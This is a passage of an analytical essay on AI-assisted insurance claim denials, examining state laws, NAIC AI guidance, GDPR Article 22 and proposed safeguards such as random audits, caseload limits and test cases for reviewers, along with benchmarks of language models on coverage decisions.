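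The Oklahoma Health Care Authority's *External medical review and clinical expertise* requires the private companies that run the state's Medicaid plans to use medical staff to review appeals of denied benefits, and bars them from using automated claim review software for those appeals. Reviewers therefore can't defer to a software recommendation, though the first denial may still sway them. Because the rule covers only appeals, it doesn't help patients who never file one.

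### Who falls outside the state laws

Most workers with employer coverage are in plans that their employer funds itself, which ERISA exempts from state insurance law. The federal rules for these plans are weaker than California's. They require a plan to consult a health professional when it decides an appeal on medical grounds, but not when it first denies a claim. Cigna's one-second signature therefore exceeded what the federal claims procedure required, although a court may still find that it breached the administrator's fiduciary duty. State laws on denials also generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, for the reasons that ended most of the state-law claims in *Lokken*.

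Home and car insurance falls outside most of these laws too. The duty of reasonable investigation still applies, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. In Florida, a bill that would have required human review of all claim denials passed the state House but failed in the Senate, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*.

The sponsor, Representative Hillary Cassel, wanted a qualified person to review every denial and verify any information that came from AI. Industry representatives answered that AI makes claims handling more efficient, that insurers use it in compliance with state rules, and that insurers remain legally responsible whether or not they use it. They are right about responsibility, but a homeowner has to sue or complain to benefit from it, whereas Cassel's requirement would have applied before the denial went out. The adjuster would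 also have had to do more than sign, since verifying a software estimate of roof damage requires looking at photographs or at the roof. In the month after a hurricane, though, an adjuster with hundreds of claims could have treated a glance at one photograph as verification.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

State regulators have relied more on guidance than on new laws. NAIC announced that its members adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI at their fall 2023 meeting, and each state can issue its own version. By April 2025, 24 states had done so and another four had issued related rules or guidance, according to a May 2025 Mondaq article. Roughly half the states had adopted the bulletin according to an October 2026 Mondaq article, so the number has hardly changed in 18 months.

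*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Houdek, 2025), the Wisconsin insurance commissioner's version of the bulletin, creates no new standard for denials. Whatever tools insurers use, their decisions must still not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". Each insurer should also have a written program for managing AI, led by senior managers. The program should cover software from vendors and include a process for telling affected customers that AI is in use.

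A doctor who signs a denial in one second doesn't necessarily violate this bulletin. If the denial is correct, the insurer can argue it was neither inaccurate nor arbitrary. A regulator could reply that a medical judgement about a patient whose file nobody opened is arbitrary even when it is correct, but the bulletin doesn't settle the question.

Human involvement comes up mainly as one of five factors that insurers should weigh when deciding how strict their controls need to be. The others include how much harm the system could do and how well the insurer can explain the outcome. This makes sense because a program that acts alone usually needs closer control than one that advises an expert. But the insurer assesses its own risk. If it adds a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends, it can report more human involvement and justify looser controls, including weaker testing, even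 though the doctor adds no check.

Regulators can ask to see the insurer's program and test results during an investigation, but there is little sign that they have punished anyone. The 2025 Mondaq article found no significant enforcement. Optro, a compliance software company, reported that no formal enforcement action under an adopted bulletin had become public by the first quarter of 2026. Optro sells to companies that worry about such actions, so it had no reason to play them down.

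### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC has since been writing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for the state examiners who inspect insurers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the supplement is not a new law, a certification or a rating system. Twelve states began trying it out in March 2026.

An examiner can use the Supplement's four parts to ask, in turn, how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, how its high-risk models work, and what data is in those models. During the trial, the working group added an explicit request for a list of the company's models, according to the staff summary in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

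Version 5.0, published in August 2026 as NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, asks an insurer whose AI directly affects consumers whether a person is involved, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. An examiner who got honest answers about PxDx would have learned most of what ProPublica later found.

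The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, suggested that the document leave out algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. Regulators refused at a meeting in December 2025 because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). If they had agreed, a company could have avoided the document's questions by having a person sign off on the decisions.

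Version 5.0 distinguishes between systems that act without a person ("automation"), systems that suggest an answer ("augmentation") and systems that provide information without suggesting an action ("support"). Its definition of direct consumer impact covers only the first two, so some influential software may still fall outside it. UnitedHealthcare's Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization would probably have counted as support, even though it could influence which parts of a file the reviewer read.

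### Version 7.0's three tests

The newest draft goes further than any of the state laws in describing what a working review looks like. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it directs examiners to consider:

- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether reversals actually happen and leave a record
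- whether the reviewer has the experience to evaluate how well the AI tool performs
- whether the insurer can show that the review works, through measures such as how often reviewers override the software or escalate a case

A Cigna medical director presumably had the authority to refuse to sign, which would meet the first test. The second test is harder to meet than it looks, because a good pediatrician may know nothing about how often the software is wrong. The third would have caused Cigna the most trouble. When a reviewer signs thousands of denials a day and reverses none, the insurer would need evidence that the system is almost perfect, because the other explanation is that the reviewer isn't checking.

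Override rates can mislead, though. Suppose software recommends 10,000 denials and 300 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 200 of the 300 has an override rate of 2%. A careless reviewer who reverses 200 recommendations at random has the same rate but catches only about six wrongful denials. Version 7.0 partly addresses this by having examiners request supporting documents instead of accepting the company's description of its controls. The working group declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters proposed.

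Other changes in version 7.0 weaken it. Examiners can now leave out simple predictive models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that regulators already see such models in insurers' rate filings. That makes sense for a formula that sets premiums, but a list of codes for refusing medical bills wouldn't normally appear in a rate filing, so an examiner who followed this reasoning could exclude a system like PxDx that no regulator had ever seen. The exclusion is optional; the industry tried to make it automatic but failed. The working group also removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", in which a fact such as a ZIP code stands in for race, though the question is relevant to the *Huskey* plaintiffs' case against State Farm.

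In August, the working group told its parent committee that it aimed to adopt the Supplement in the fall, according to the committee's NAIC minutes. The group planned to put version 7.0 to a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting, held in Dallas from November 14 to 17 (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it adopted the Supplement there.

Adoption would give examiners across the country a common text, but it would not require them to use it or insurers to give reviewers more time. The answers are also confidential, so if an examiner learned that an insurer's doctors override the software once in 5,000 cases, the patients whose care those doctors refused would not be told.

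California may go beyond the NAIC's work. Its insurance department is surveying the public and insurers about AI and will hold a workshop on December 15, 2026, to inform possible new rules, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress could override state rules on AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. The order can't repeal those laws, but it directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws and Congress had stalled.

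Supporters of a single national standard argue that 50 sets of rules would burden AI companies and slow development. The NAIC opposes overriding the states on insurance. In a March 2026 brief, described in another Mondaq article, it argued that insurers have the same legal obligations whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision, and that a federal override would discard the supervisory system states have already built. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association similarly asked Congress to handle national risks and leave states free to govern AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Competing bills in Congress seem unlikely to advance soon, so for now the dispute is mostly about what a future law might contain.

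A general federal ban on state AI laws might not affect state insurance laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law doesn't displace a state law that regulates insurance unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. California could therefore argue that SB 1120 would survive a ban that doesn't mention insurance. Its argument would be weaker for a general AI law that also covers insurers. But McCarran-Ferguson is an ordinary statute, so Congress could override it by explicitly applying the ban to insurance.

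Even then, much of the law on human review would remain. California required a licensed clinician to make medical denials before SB 1120, and the duty to investigate claims doesn't mention AI. States would probably lose the provisions that single out software, such as the limits on group data and the right to inspect algorithms. An examiner could still ask how many denials a doctor signed in an hour, since that question is about the doctor. Patients in Medicare Advantage and self-funded employer plans would notice little difference, because these state laws mostly don't protect them now.

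### The European test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay an insurance claim almost certainly has such effects, because it denies the customer money under a contract.

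The word "solely" creates the same problem as in Maryland and Nebraska, but European regulators addressed it early. In guidelines first published in 2017, they warned companies that they can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so under this reading a denial signed in one second is still an automated decision.

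In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise neither company would be answerable, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused the loan.

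Like SCHUFA, a company that sells insurers a fraud score or a forecast leaves the final decision to its customer. In the United States, this largely protects the company from liability. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, however, the score could count as the decision even though an adjuster signs the denial.

It is less certain how strongly an insurer has to rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. An insurer would be in a similar position if its adjusters rejected 97 of every 100 low-scoring claims. EviCore's algorithm, as former employees describe it, sends low-scoring requests to a nurse or doctor. If those reviewers approve most of the requests, the score doesn't determine the result, and the algorithm might fall outside the ruling. An insurer could also argue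 that paying a claim under an existing policy is different, because the ruling concerned credit scores and the making of contracts, but the reasoning about scores seems to apply to both.

Article 22 allows a company to automate denials only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the customer explicitly agrees. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has the right to have a person step in, to give their side and to contest the decision. Health data gets extra protection, so a health insurer would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €20 million if that is higher. The NAIC's model law on claims ordinarily caps fines at $100,000.

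The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list leaves out claims handling by private insurers and any use of AI in home or car insurance. An insurer could therefore face strict duties for software that sets a patient's premium but not for software that refuses the same patient's claim. The list does cover systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a European version of Michigan's MiDAS would probably be high-risk.

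For the uses on the list, the act requires designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias and to let them override or disregard the system's output. The organization using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the first two tests in the NAIC's version 7.0. In a 2025 opinion, the EU's insurance authority recommended governance and human oversight for insurers' other AI systems, including those for claims, but its recommendations have much less force than a fine.

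### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes if the law describes the job well enough. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes that. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found little evidence that people can do the checking these policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty systems seem safe, which helps governments adopt systems they should have rejected. He also argued that the policies shift the blame for errors from the people who chose the software to the people who operate it.

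Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies well to the NAIC's bulletin. An insurer that can relax its controls because a doctor signs each denial is getting the reassurance he warns about. The state laws that forbid relying "solely" on AI carry the same risk, because a legislature may stop asking whether the software works well once an insurer can say that a doctor makes every decision.

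He would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. An insurer under such a rule would have to show how often its reviewers catch errors. A promise that they verify the evidence, like the one UnitedHealthcare's committee made, wouldn't be enough.

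Defenders of human oversight accept much of this criticism. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. The person may be there to catch errors, but also to give reasons, treat someone with respect, slow the process down or take responsibility. Some of these purposes matter to a patient even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software. For example, a doctor who has read the file can tell the family why the insurer refused and listen to an objection. But each purpose requires the doctor to know something about the case, so none of them justifies signing a denial after one second.

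In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Oxford researcher Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He argues that democracies have the same worry about officials and respond by building institutions that check them. A claims reviewer could likewise be required to justify decisions to someone with the power to overrule them. In insurance, however, the institution closest to the reviewer is the insurer, which saves money when the reviewer agrees to a denial.

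Green's objection is most convincing against laws that require only that a person take part. It is weaker against California's law, which requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, because a regulator can check whether the doctor did so. Repealing the weaker laws would not get rid of bad software either. An insurer that needed no signature could let its programs issue medical denials directly, much as Michigan's agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings. The state later reversed those findings about twice as often as the ones in which staff took part. Green could answer that Michigan should have tested the system before adopting it, and that comparing a few hundred of its accusations with employers' weekly pay records would probably have exposed the false averages before anyone lost money.

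## What would make review catch wrongful denials?

As of mid-2026, no study had compared how often insurers wrongly deny care with and without automation, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. The evidence for most proposed safeguards therefore comes indirectly, from audits, arithmetic and experiments in other fields. An insurer that saves money on each denial has little reason to look for its own mistakes, so a safeguard also has to be hard to satisfy with paperwork alone.

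### Software that can only approve

The most common safeguard allows software to approve a request or pass it to a person, but not to refuse one on medical grounds. MACPAC interviewed state officials, insurers, vendors and groups representing doctors and patients, and the interviewees that let software make decisions consistently described this arrangement. Its main benefit is speed. Vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds.

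The software does not deny any requests, but it changes what reviewers expect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests fail the insurer's criteria. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 finds that nine in ten are valid. If software first approves 700, including five that fail, the reviewer gets the other 300, of which 95, nearly a third, fail. The reviewer also knows that the software approved none of these 300. The remaining 205 are valid, but a doctor in a hurry may treat the lack of software approval as a reason to refuse them.

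An insurer could make a file's presence in the review queue a weaker sign that the software would deny it by mixing in, unlabeled, some requests the software would have approved. The insurer could let those approvals stand whatever the reviewer decided, so the patients would risk nothing. Reviewing 100 such files at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. The insurer would want to know whether a reviewer who refused many of them was finding the software's mistakes or making new ones.

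An insurer can follow an approve-only rule and still deny as much as before. It can raise the threshold so that fewer requests pass, as former employees say EviCore did. It can also let software refuse requests for being incomplete, which doesn't count as a medical judgement. One state told MACPAC that its Medicaid system does this, though the clinic also receives an explanation of the problem and instructions to resubmit. Such a refusal is harmless if the document is missing, but in its 2019 sample of Medicare Advantage denials, HHS OIG found an insurer that had refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for lack of records it had already received.

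MACPAC wants CMS to state clearly that a qualified person must review every medical denial in privately run Medicaid plans. MACPAC doesn't expect this to change much, since the plans it interviewed said they already do it. The rule would prevent insurers from fully automating medical denials, but it would do little about the wrongful denials that people are signing now.

### Limits on caseload

A regulator could cap the number of denials a doctor signs in a day, or set a minimum time for each. Either rule would prohibit Cigna's 1.2-second signatures. It is less certain that either would make doctors more accurate, because the experiments on automation bias found only a weak connection between time spent and accuracy.

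A cap on denials could lead an insurer to approve more requests. If a doctor may sign 40 denials a day and the insurer wants to refuse 60 requests, it has to hire another doctor, make patients wait, or approve 20 of them. Legal deadlines limit the waiting, so the insurer may well approve the 20 least doubtful. A cap on all files would slow approvals too, so more patients with valid requests would wait.

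If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, requiring at least ten minutes per denial would raise the cost of that time from about seven cents to $33. The insurer would still keep most of what it saves by refusing a valid claim for a $350 blood test. The minimum would give doctors time to read a file, which they didn't have at Cigna, but they could leave it open while doing something else, and computer logs wouldn't show whether they had read it.

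### Deciding before the recommendation appears

Under another proposal, the reviewer reads the file and records a decision before seeing what the software or the nurse recommends. The reviewer may then change the decision, but the original stays on record.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice would probably help only in part. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, though the experiment can't show how many would have erred if they had seen the AI's answer first. Insurers could still benefit from good advice if they showed it second, since AI helped doctors in either order in the 2026 diagnosis trial.

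Reviewers would need more time because they would have to find the evidence themselves. The insurer could limit the extra work by using the method on a random tenth of files. If that added eight minutes to each of 1,000 files a month, the total would be about 133 hours, less than one full-time job. The insurer would learn how much the recommendation affects decisions. If reviewers approve 30% of requests on their own but only 20% after seeing the recommendation, an independent doctor can check the files where they changed their minds.

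Reviewers could defeat the method by entering "deny" for every file at the first step. They might think this reasonable in an approve-only system, where every file they see has already failed a test. The unlabeled valid requests described above would reveal which reviewers do this.

### Test cases in the queue

An insurer or regulator could also test reviewers with files for which it already knows the correct decision, including valid requests with a false recommendation to deny. The share of false recommendations that reviewers catch measures their attention much more directly than the override rates in the NAIC's draft questions.

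Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 such requests, or 60%, and in the same month reverse 120 real recommendations, all correctly. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 200 recommendations were wrong and 80 patients received wrongful denials. With only 50 test cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, so the number of wrongful denials could be between about 40 and 140.

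Test cases may also improve attention if reviewers see their results. In the blood-cell experiment, feedback that included more cancerous cells improved attention but also led to more false alarms. In claims review, a false alarm is an unnecessary approval, which the insurer pays for. Reviewing 50 test files a month would take each reviewer about eight hours, or 5% of a 160-hour month.

The test would be less reliable if the insurer wrote it. The insurer could plant errors too obvious to miss, such as another patient's name on the scan, or treat its own past denials as correct, as CVS did when it tested its classifier. Denials that independent reviewers have overturned would make better test cases, especially if the regulator kept the answers.

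### An audit of 400 denials

Test cases measure how well reviewers catch planted errors. Somebody has to check a random sample of real denials to find out how many are wrong.

Suppose a regulator picks 400 denials at random from those that nobody appealed. Independent reviewers decide each case again and find that 40, or 10%, were wrong. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one random sample to another, is

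√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 7% to 13%. If the insurer issued 100,000 unappealed denials that year, it wrongly refused about 10,000 requests, give or take 3,000.

Appeals can't supply this number, however many there are, because patients choose whether to appeal. The audit selects denials at random, so a patient too ill to write a letter is as likely to be in the sample as one with a lawyer in the family. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 400 files would give nearly the same precision for a million denials as for 100,000.

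For the nursing denials of June 2024, the appeal data are consistent with anywhere from 17 to 99 wrongful denials in every 100, even assuming that every successful appeal corrected a real error. If an audit found that 10% of the 82 unchallenged denials in every 100 were wrong, the range would narrow to between 23 and 28.

The interval accounts for chance in sampling but not for auditors' mistakes. Suppose 5% of the denials were wrong, and the auditors recognized 90% of those but also marked 5% of the sound denials as wrong. They would report an error rate of about 9%, nearly double the true rate, because sound denials are so much more common. The three-doctor panel in HHS OIG's file review guarded against marking sound denials as wrong, but it generally met only when the first doctor thought the care was necessary, so it was less likely to catch wrongful denials that the first doctor had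 missed.

An audit can also catch errors that careful reviewers would repeat. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its rules allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. The reviewer may have read the file closely and applied the rule correctly, but the rule itself was wrong because Medicare's coverage policy didn't contain it.

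### What audits cost and who runs them

At half an hour per file and $200 an hour, one reading of 400 files costs $40,000, and three readings cost $120,000. Some files don't need a doctor. Of the 430 cases in the HHS OIG sample, 268 needed only a coding expert.

CMS already examines a sample of denials when it audits Medicare Advantage insurers, but as of 2022 it did not calculate an error rate from that sample. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* reported that most states did not routinely check a sample of Medicaid denials. MACPAC (2023) reported that thirteen states did some clinical audits and found inappropriate denials.

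In 2023 HHS OIG urged CMS to make states regularly review samples of denials. CMS did not say whether it agreed, according to *‘Concerns about access to care’ raised by OIG findings on prior authorization*, an article from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. MACPAC then asked Congress, in *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), to require these audits and let each state choose who conducts them. The audits would add less than $500 million to spending over ten years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *MACPAC suggests changes Medicaid appeals process*.

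Letting states choose the auditor is sensible because their resources differ, but a state could choose a company that depends on insurers for other business. Insurers could also shrink the pool of denials subject to audit by recording refusals as withdrawn requests or by approving only part of what the doctor asked for. The audit should therefore draw its sample from all requests that the insurer did not approve in full.

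Insurers supply the files, and HHS OIG could not verify that they had sent everything. In a few cases, including the Botox refusal, insurers noticed their errors while preparing the files and reversed the denials. But an insurer could fix only the 40 errors in the sample and leave the other 9,960 uncorrected, so a penalty should depend on the estimated total.

### Automatic external review

Outside review is automatic after a failed Medicare Advantage appeal, but in Medicaid the patient usually has to request it. HFMA reports that Medicaid plans upheld 64% of appealed denials in 2019 and that patients took only 2% of the upheld denials to a state hearing.

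Automatic review would have covered all 64. MACPAC (2024) recommended a weaker measure, an independent medical review that patients could choose, with automatic review only in certain situations. More patients might choose a medical review than a formal hearing, but given the 2% figure, many would probably request neither.

Even an automatic review of this kind begins with an appeal, so it doesn't reach patients who never file one. Sending every denial to an outside doctor would reach them, but Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 1,070 full-time doctors and cost roughly $410 million a year. Reviewing denials before they took effect would also delay answers, so it makes most sense for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as ending a nursing stay.

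Insurers can also avoid the outside reviewer by giving in to appeals, while making the same first decisions about everyone else.

### Publishing overturn rates by contractor

Insurers already have to record the results of appeals, so publishing each contractor's overturn rate would take little extra work. It would let employers and regulators see which companies' denials are often overturned. Public data are still scarce. According to MACPAC, only 14 states published any data on denials or appeals in their Medicaid plans in 2023.

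If the rate is published alone, a contractor could look better by rejecting valid appeals or by approving requests only from people likely to appeal. Bair also cautions that few people may appeal because appealing is burdensome, so a low appeal rate shouldn't count in a contractor's favor.

Recording the reasons for refusals in WISeR, as Bair wants, would add useful detail. If most of a contractor's reversals involved a requirement to try another treatment first, the regulator should look at the contractor's rules before blaming its reviewers.

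Comparing contractors by audited error rate would be fairer, but it takes more files. If 400 audited files were split evenly among ten contractors, each would have 40, and a contractor with four errors would have an error rate of 10%, give or take about nine percentage points. With 400 files per contractor, an audit could just about distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%.

### Choosing which files people read

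If doctors can't read every file closely, an insurer has to decide which ones they should. A simulation by Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, suggests that this choice matters a great deal. They used software to assign diagnosis codes to 19,827 admissions at a Boston hospital, then calculated what would happen if people corrected a fifth of them. Their score for payment errors counts an extra code half as much as a missed one and gives more weight to errors in expensive admissions.

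| How the 20% were chosen | Reduction in the payment-error score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 20.0% |
| Where the software was least confident | 19.7% |
| Where the most money was estimated to be at stake | 43.2% |
| With advance knowledge of every error | 47.4% |

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring method, since choosing files by money will reduce a score that counts money. But this way of choosing files also did better than random review on a standard measure of accuracy that ignores payment (0.742 against 0.678). It still cut the money-based score by 30.2% when the simulated reviewers left 30% of the errors uncorrected.

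The simulation covered hospital billing and did not include denials of care. Its simulated reviewers never introduced new mistakes. The larger problem for insurance is that ranking requests by cost would protect the insurer's money rather than patients. The insurer would send the most expensive requests for review, much as CVS's and UnitedHealthcare's models took the savings from a denial into account. To protect patients, it would have to rank proposed denials by the chance that each is wrong and the harm it would do. The denial of a scan that might reveal cancer could then be reviewed before the denial of a more expensive operation that can safely wait.

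The second row is a reason for caution about systems that send people the files the software is unsure about. This method did no better than chance, though it did somewhat better when people reviewed half the files. Targeted review also can't replace a random audit, because the error rate among files chosen for being risky is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

### The case for more automation

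The strongest argument for giving software more of the work is that people also do it badly. For example, an insurer in the HHS OIG sample refused spinal injections to a patient with osteoarthritis because it thought Medicare limited the number of injections per section of the spine in each session. The policy it cited had no such limit.

Doctors also disagree about what a file contains. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, two physicians read the same 100 hospital admission notes and listed the patients' signs and symptoms. When one recorded a symptom, the other agreed about 77% of the time. The physicians' agreement scored 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with one of them was nearly as high, at 0.69, though the task was to find symptoms, not to decide coverage.

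People seem to agree more about coverage itself when someone has already laid out the facts. For a test of cancer-drug coverage in South Korea, cancer specialists and a utilization review nurse initially agreed on 211 of 222 invented cases (95%), each a short list of facts. Real files are longer and messier, and Chen, Hsu and Chen cite research in which professional medical coders agreed on as few as 60% to 80% of complex cases.

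Software can also answer within seconds and apply the same rule to everyone. That consistency is dangerous when the rule is wrong. A patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to denials of care for large numbers of people. But once someone finds such an error, one correction fixes it for everyone, which is harder to achieve with hundreds of reviewers.

### Language models on coverage decisions

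The 222 Korean cases come from *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, in which Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) gave six language models the official rules and asked whether each patient qualified for a drug. The patient qualified in a third of the cases and didn't in another third, and the remaining third lacked a necessary fact. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

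| Correct answer | Share of cases the models got right |
| --- | --- |
| Patient qualifies | 93.2% to 98.6% |
| Patient doesn't qualify | 86.5% to 97.3% |
| Not enough information | 44.6% to 70.3% |

The models failed to approve between 1% and 7% of the patients who qualified, and failed to refuse between 3% and 14% of those who didn't. In 196 of the 235 wrong answers, the model filled in a missing fact, and in 188 of those it treated the patient as qualified. Another 20 came from misapplying the criteria, for example by adding a restriction that the rules didn't contain, the same mistake as in the spinal injection case.

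A guess in the patient's favor does the patient little harm if the insurer stands by it. In Korea, where the insurer reviews bills after treatment, the hospital could lose the cost of the drug. A US insurer using such a model to approve requests would pay for care it might not owe, so it would have a reason to make the model more cautious. If the model were too cautious, it would classify more valid requests as doubtful.

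*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) proposes a design that might reduce the guessing. Fixed rules determine what a bill requires, and the language model checks only whether the notes document it. The system can then classify the claim as supported, unsupported, missing documentation, or impossible for it to evaluate. Offering that last option isn't enough by itself, since the models in the Korean test often didn't use the "undeterminable" option they were given. An insurer could also treat every missing document as grounds for denial, unless a rule required it to ask for the document first.

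*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that covers the whole review, using a simulated insurer with a handbook of 1,290 documents. AI agents had to take in a request, check the policy, carry out the nurse's and medical director's reviews, and issue a decision. The best system, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of the insurer's tasks. It passed ten of the 25 tasks on all three attempts and failed 14 every time, so retrying rarely helped.

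The scoring was strict enough that an agent could fail for a skipped step or a poor letter, so these failures are not a count of wrongful denials. When two systems received all 25 tasks in one session, their success rates fell from 32.0% to 2.7% and from 17.3% to 1.3%, and they left most cases unfinished. Insurers can avoid this problem by giving each case its own session, which is cheaper than hiring more doctors.

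Newer models have replaced those used in the two tests and may do better. Neither test had clinicians decide all the same cases under the same conditions, so neither shows whether the software did better or worse than the people it might replace.

### Using software to find wrongful denials

Insurers mostly use software to find requests they might refuse. The same technology could search past denials for requests they should have approved. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which presents a collection of coverage rules for training and testing such software, suggests that regulators could use software that predicts the outcome of appeals.

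Running a model on all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would cost far less than the $410 million for doctors to read every file. The models in the Korean test cost at most $0.10 per case, or about $410,000 in total. The best system in *χ-Bench* cost $6.47 per task, which would bring the total to about $27 million.

Suppose 1,000 unappealed denials include 100 wrongful ones, 300 with missing documents and 600 sound ones. A model flags 95% of the wrongful denials, 40% of those with missing documents and 5% of the sound ones. Doctors would read 245 files instead of 1,000, including 95 of the 100 wrongful denials. These rates are roughly in line with the Korean results, but real records would probably produce more mistakes. The models' bias toward predicting that a patient qualifies would do less damage here, because a doctor would check each flag before the insurer paid.

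A model trained on appeals would learn mostly from the kinds of patients who appeal, and it might miss wrongful denials among other patients. Insurers also have little reason to search for claims they owe, so a regulator would probably have to run the software or require insurers to use it. An insurer running the software itself could set the threshold so high that almost nothing was flagged. A random audit of the unflagged denials would expose this.
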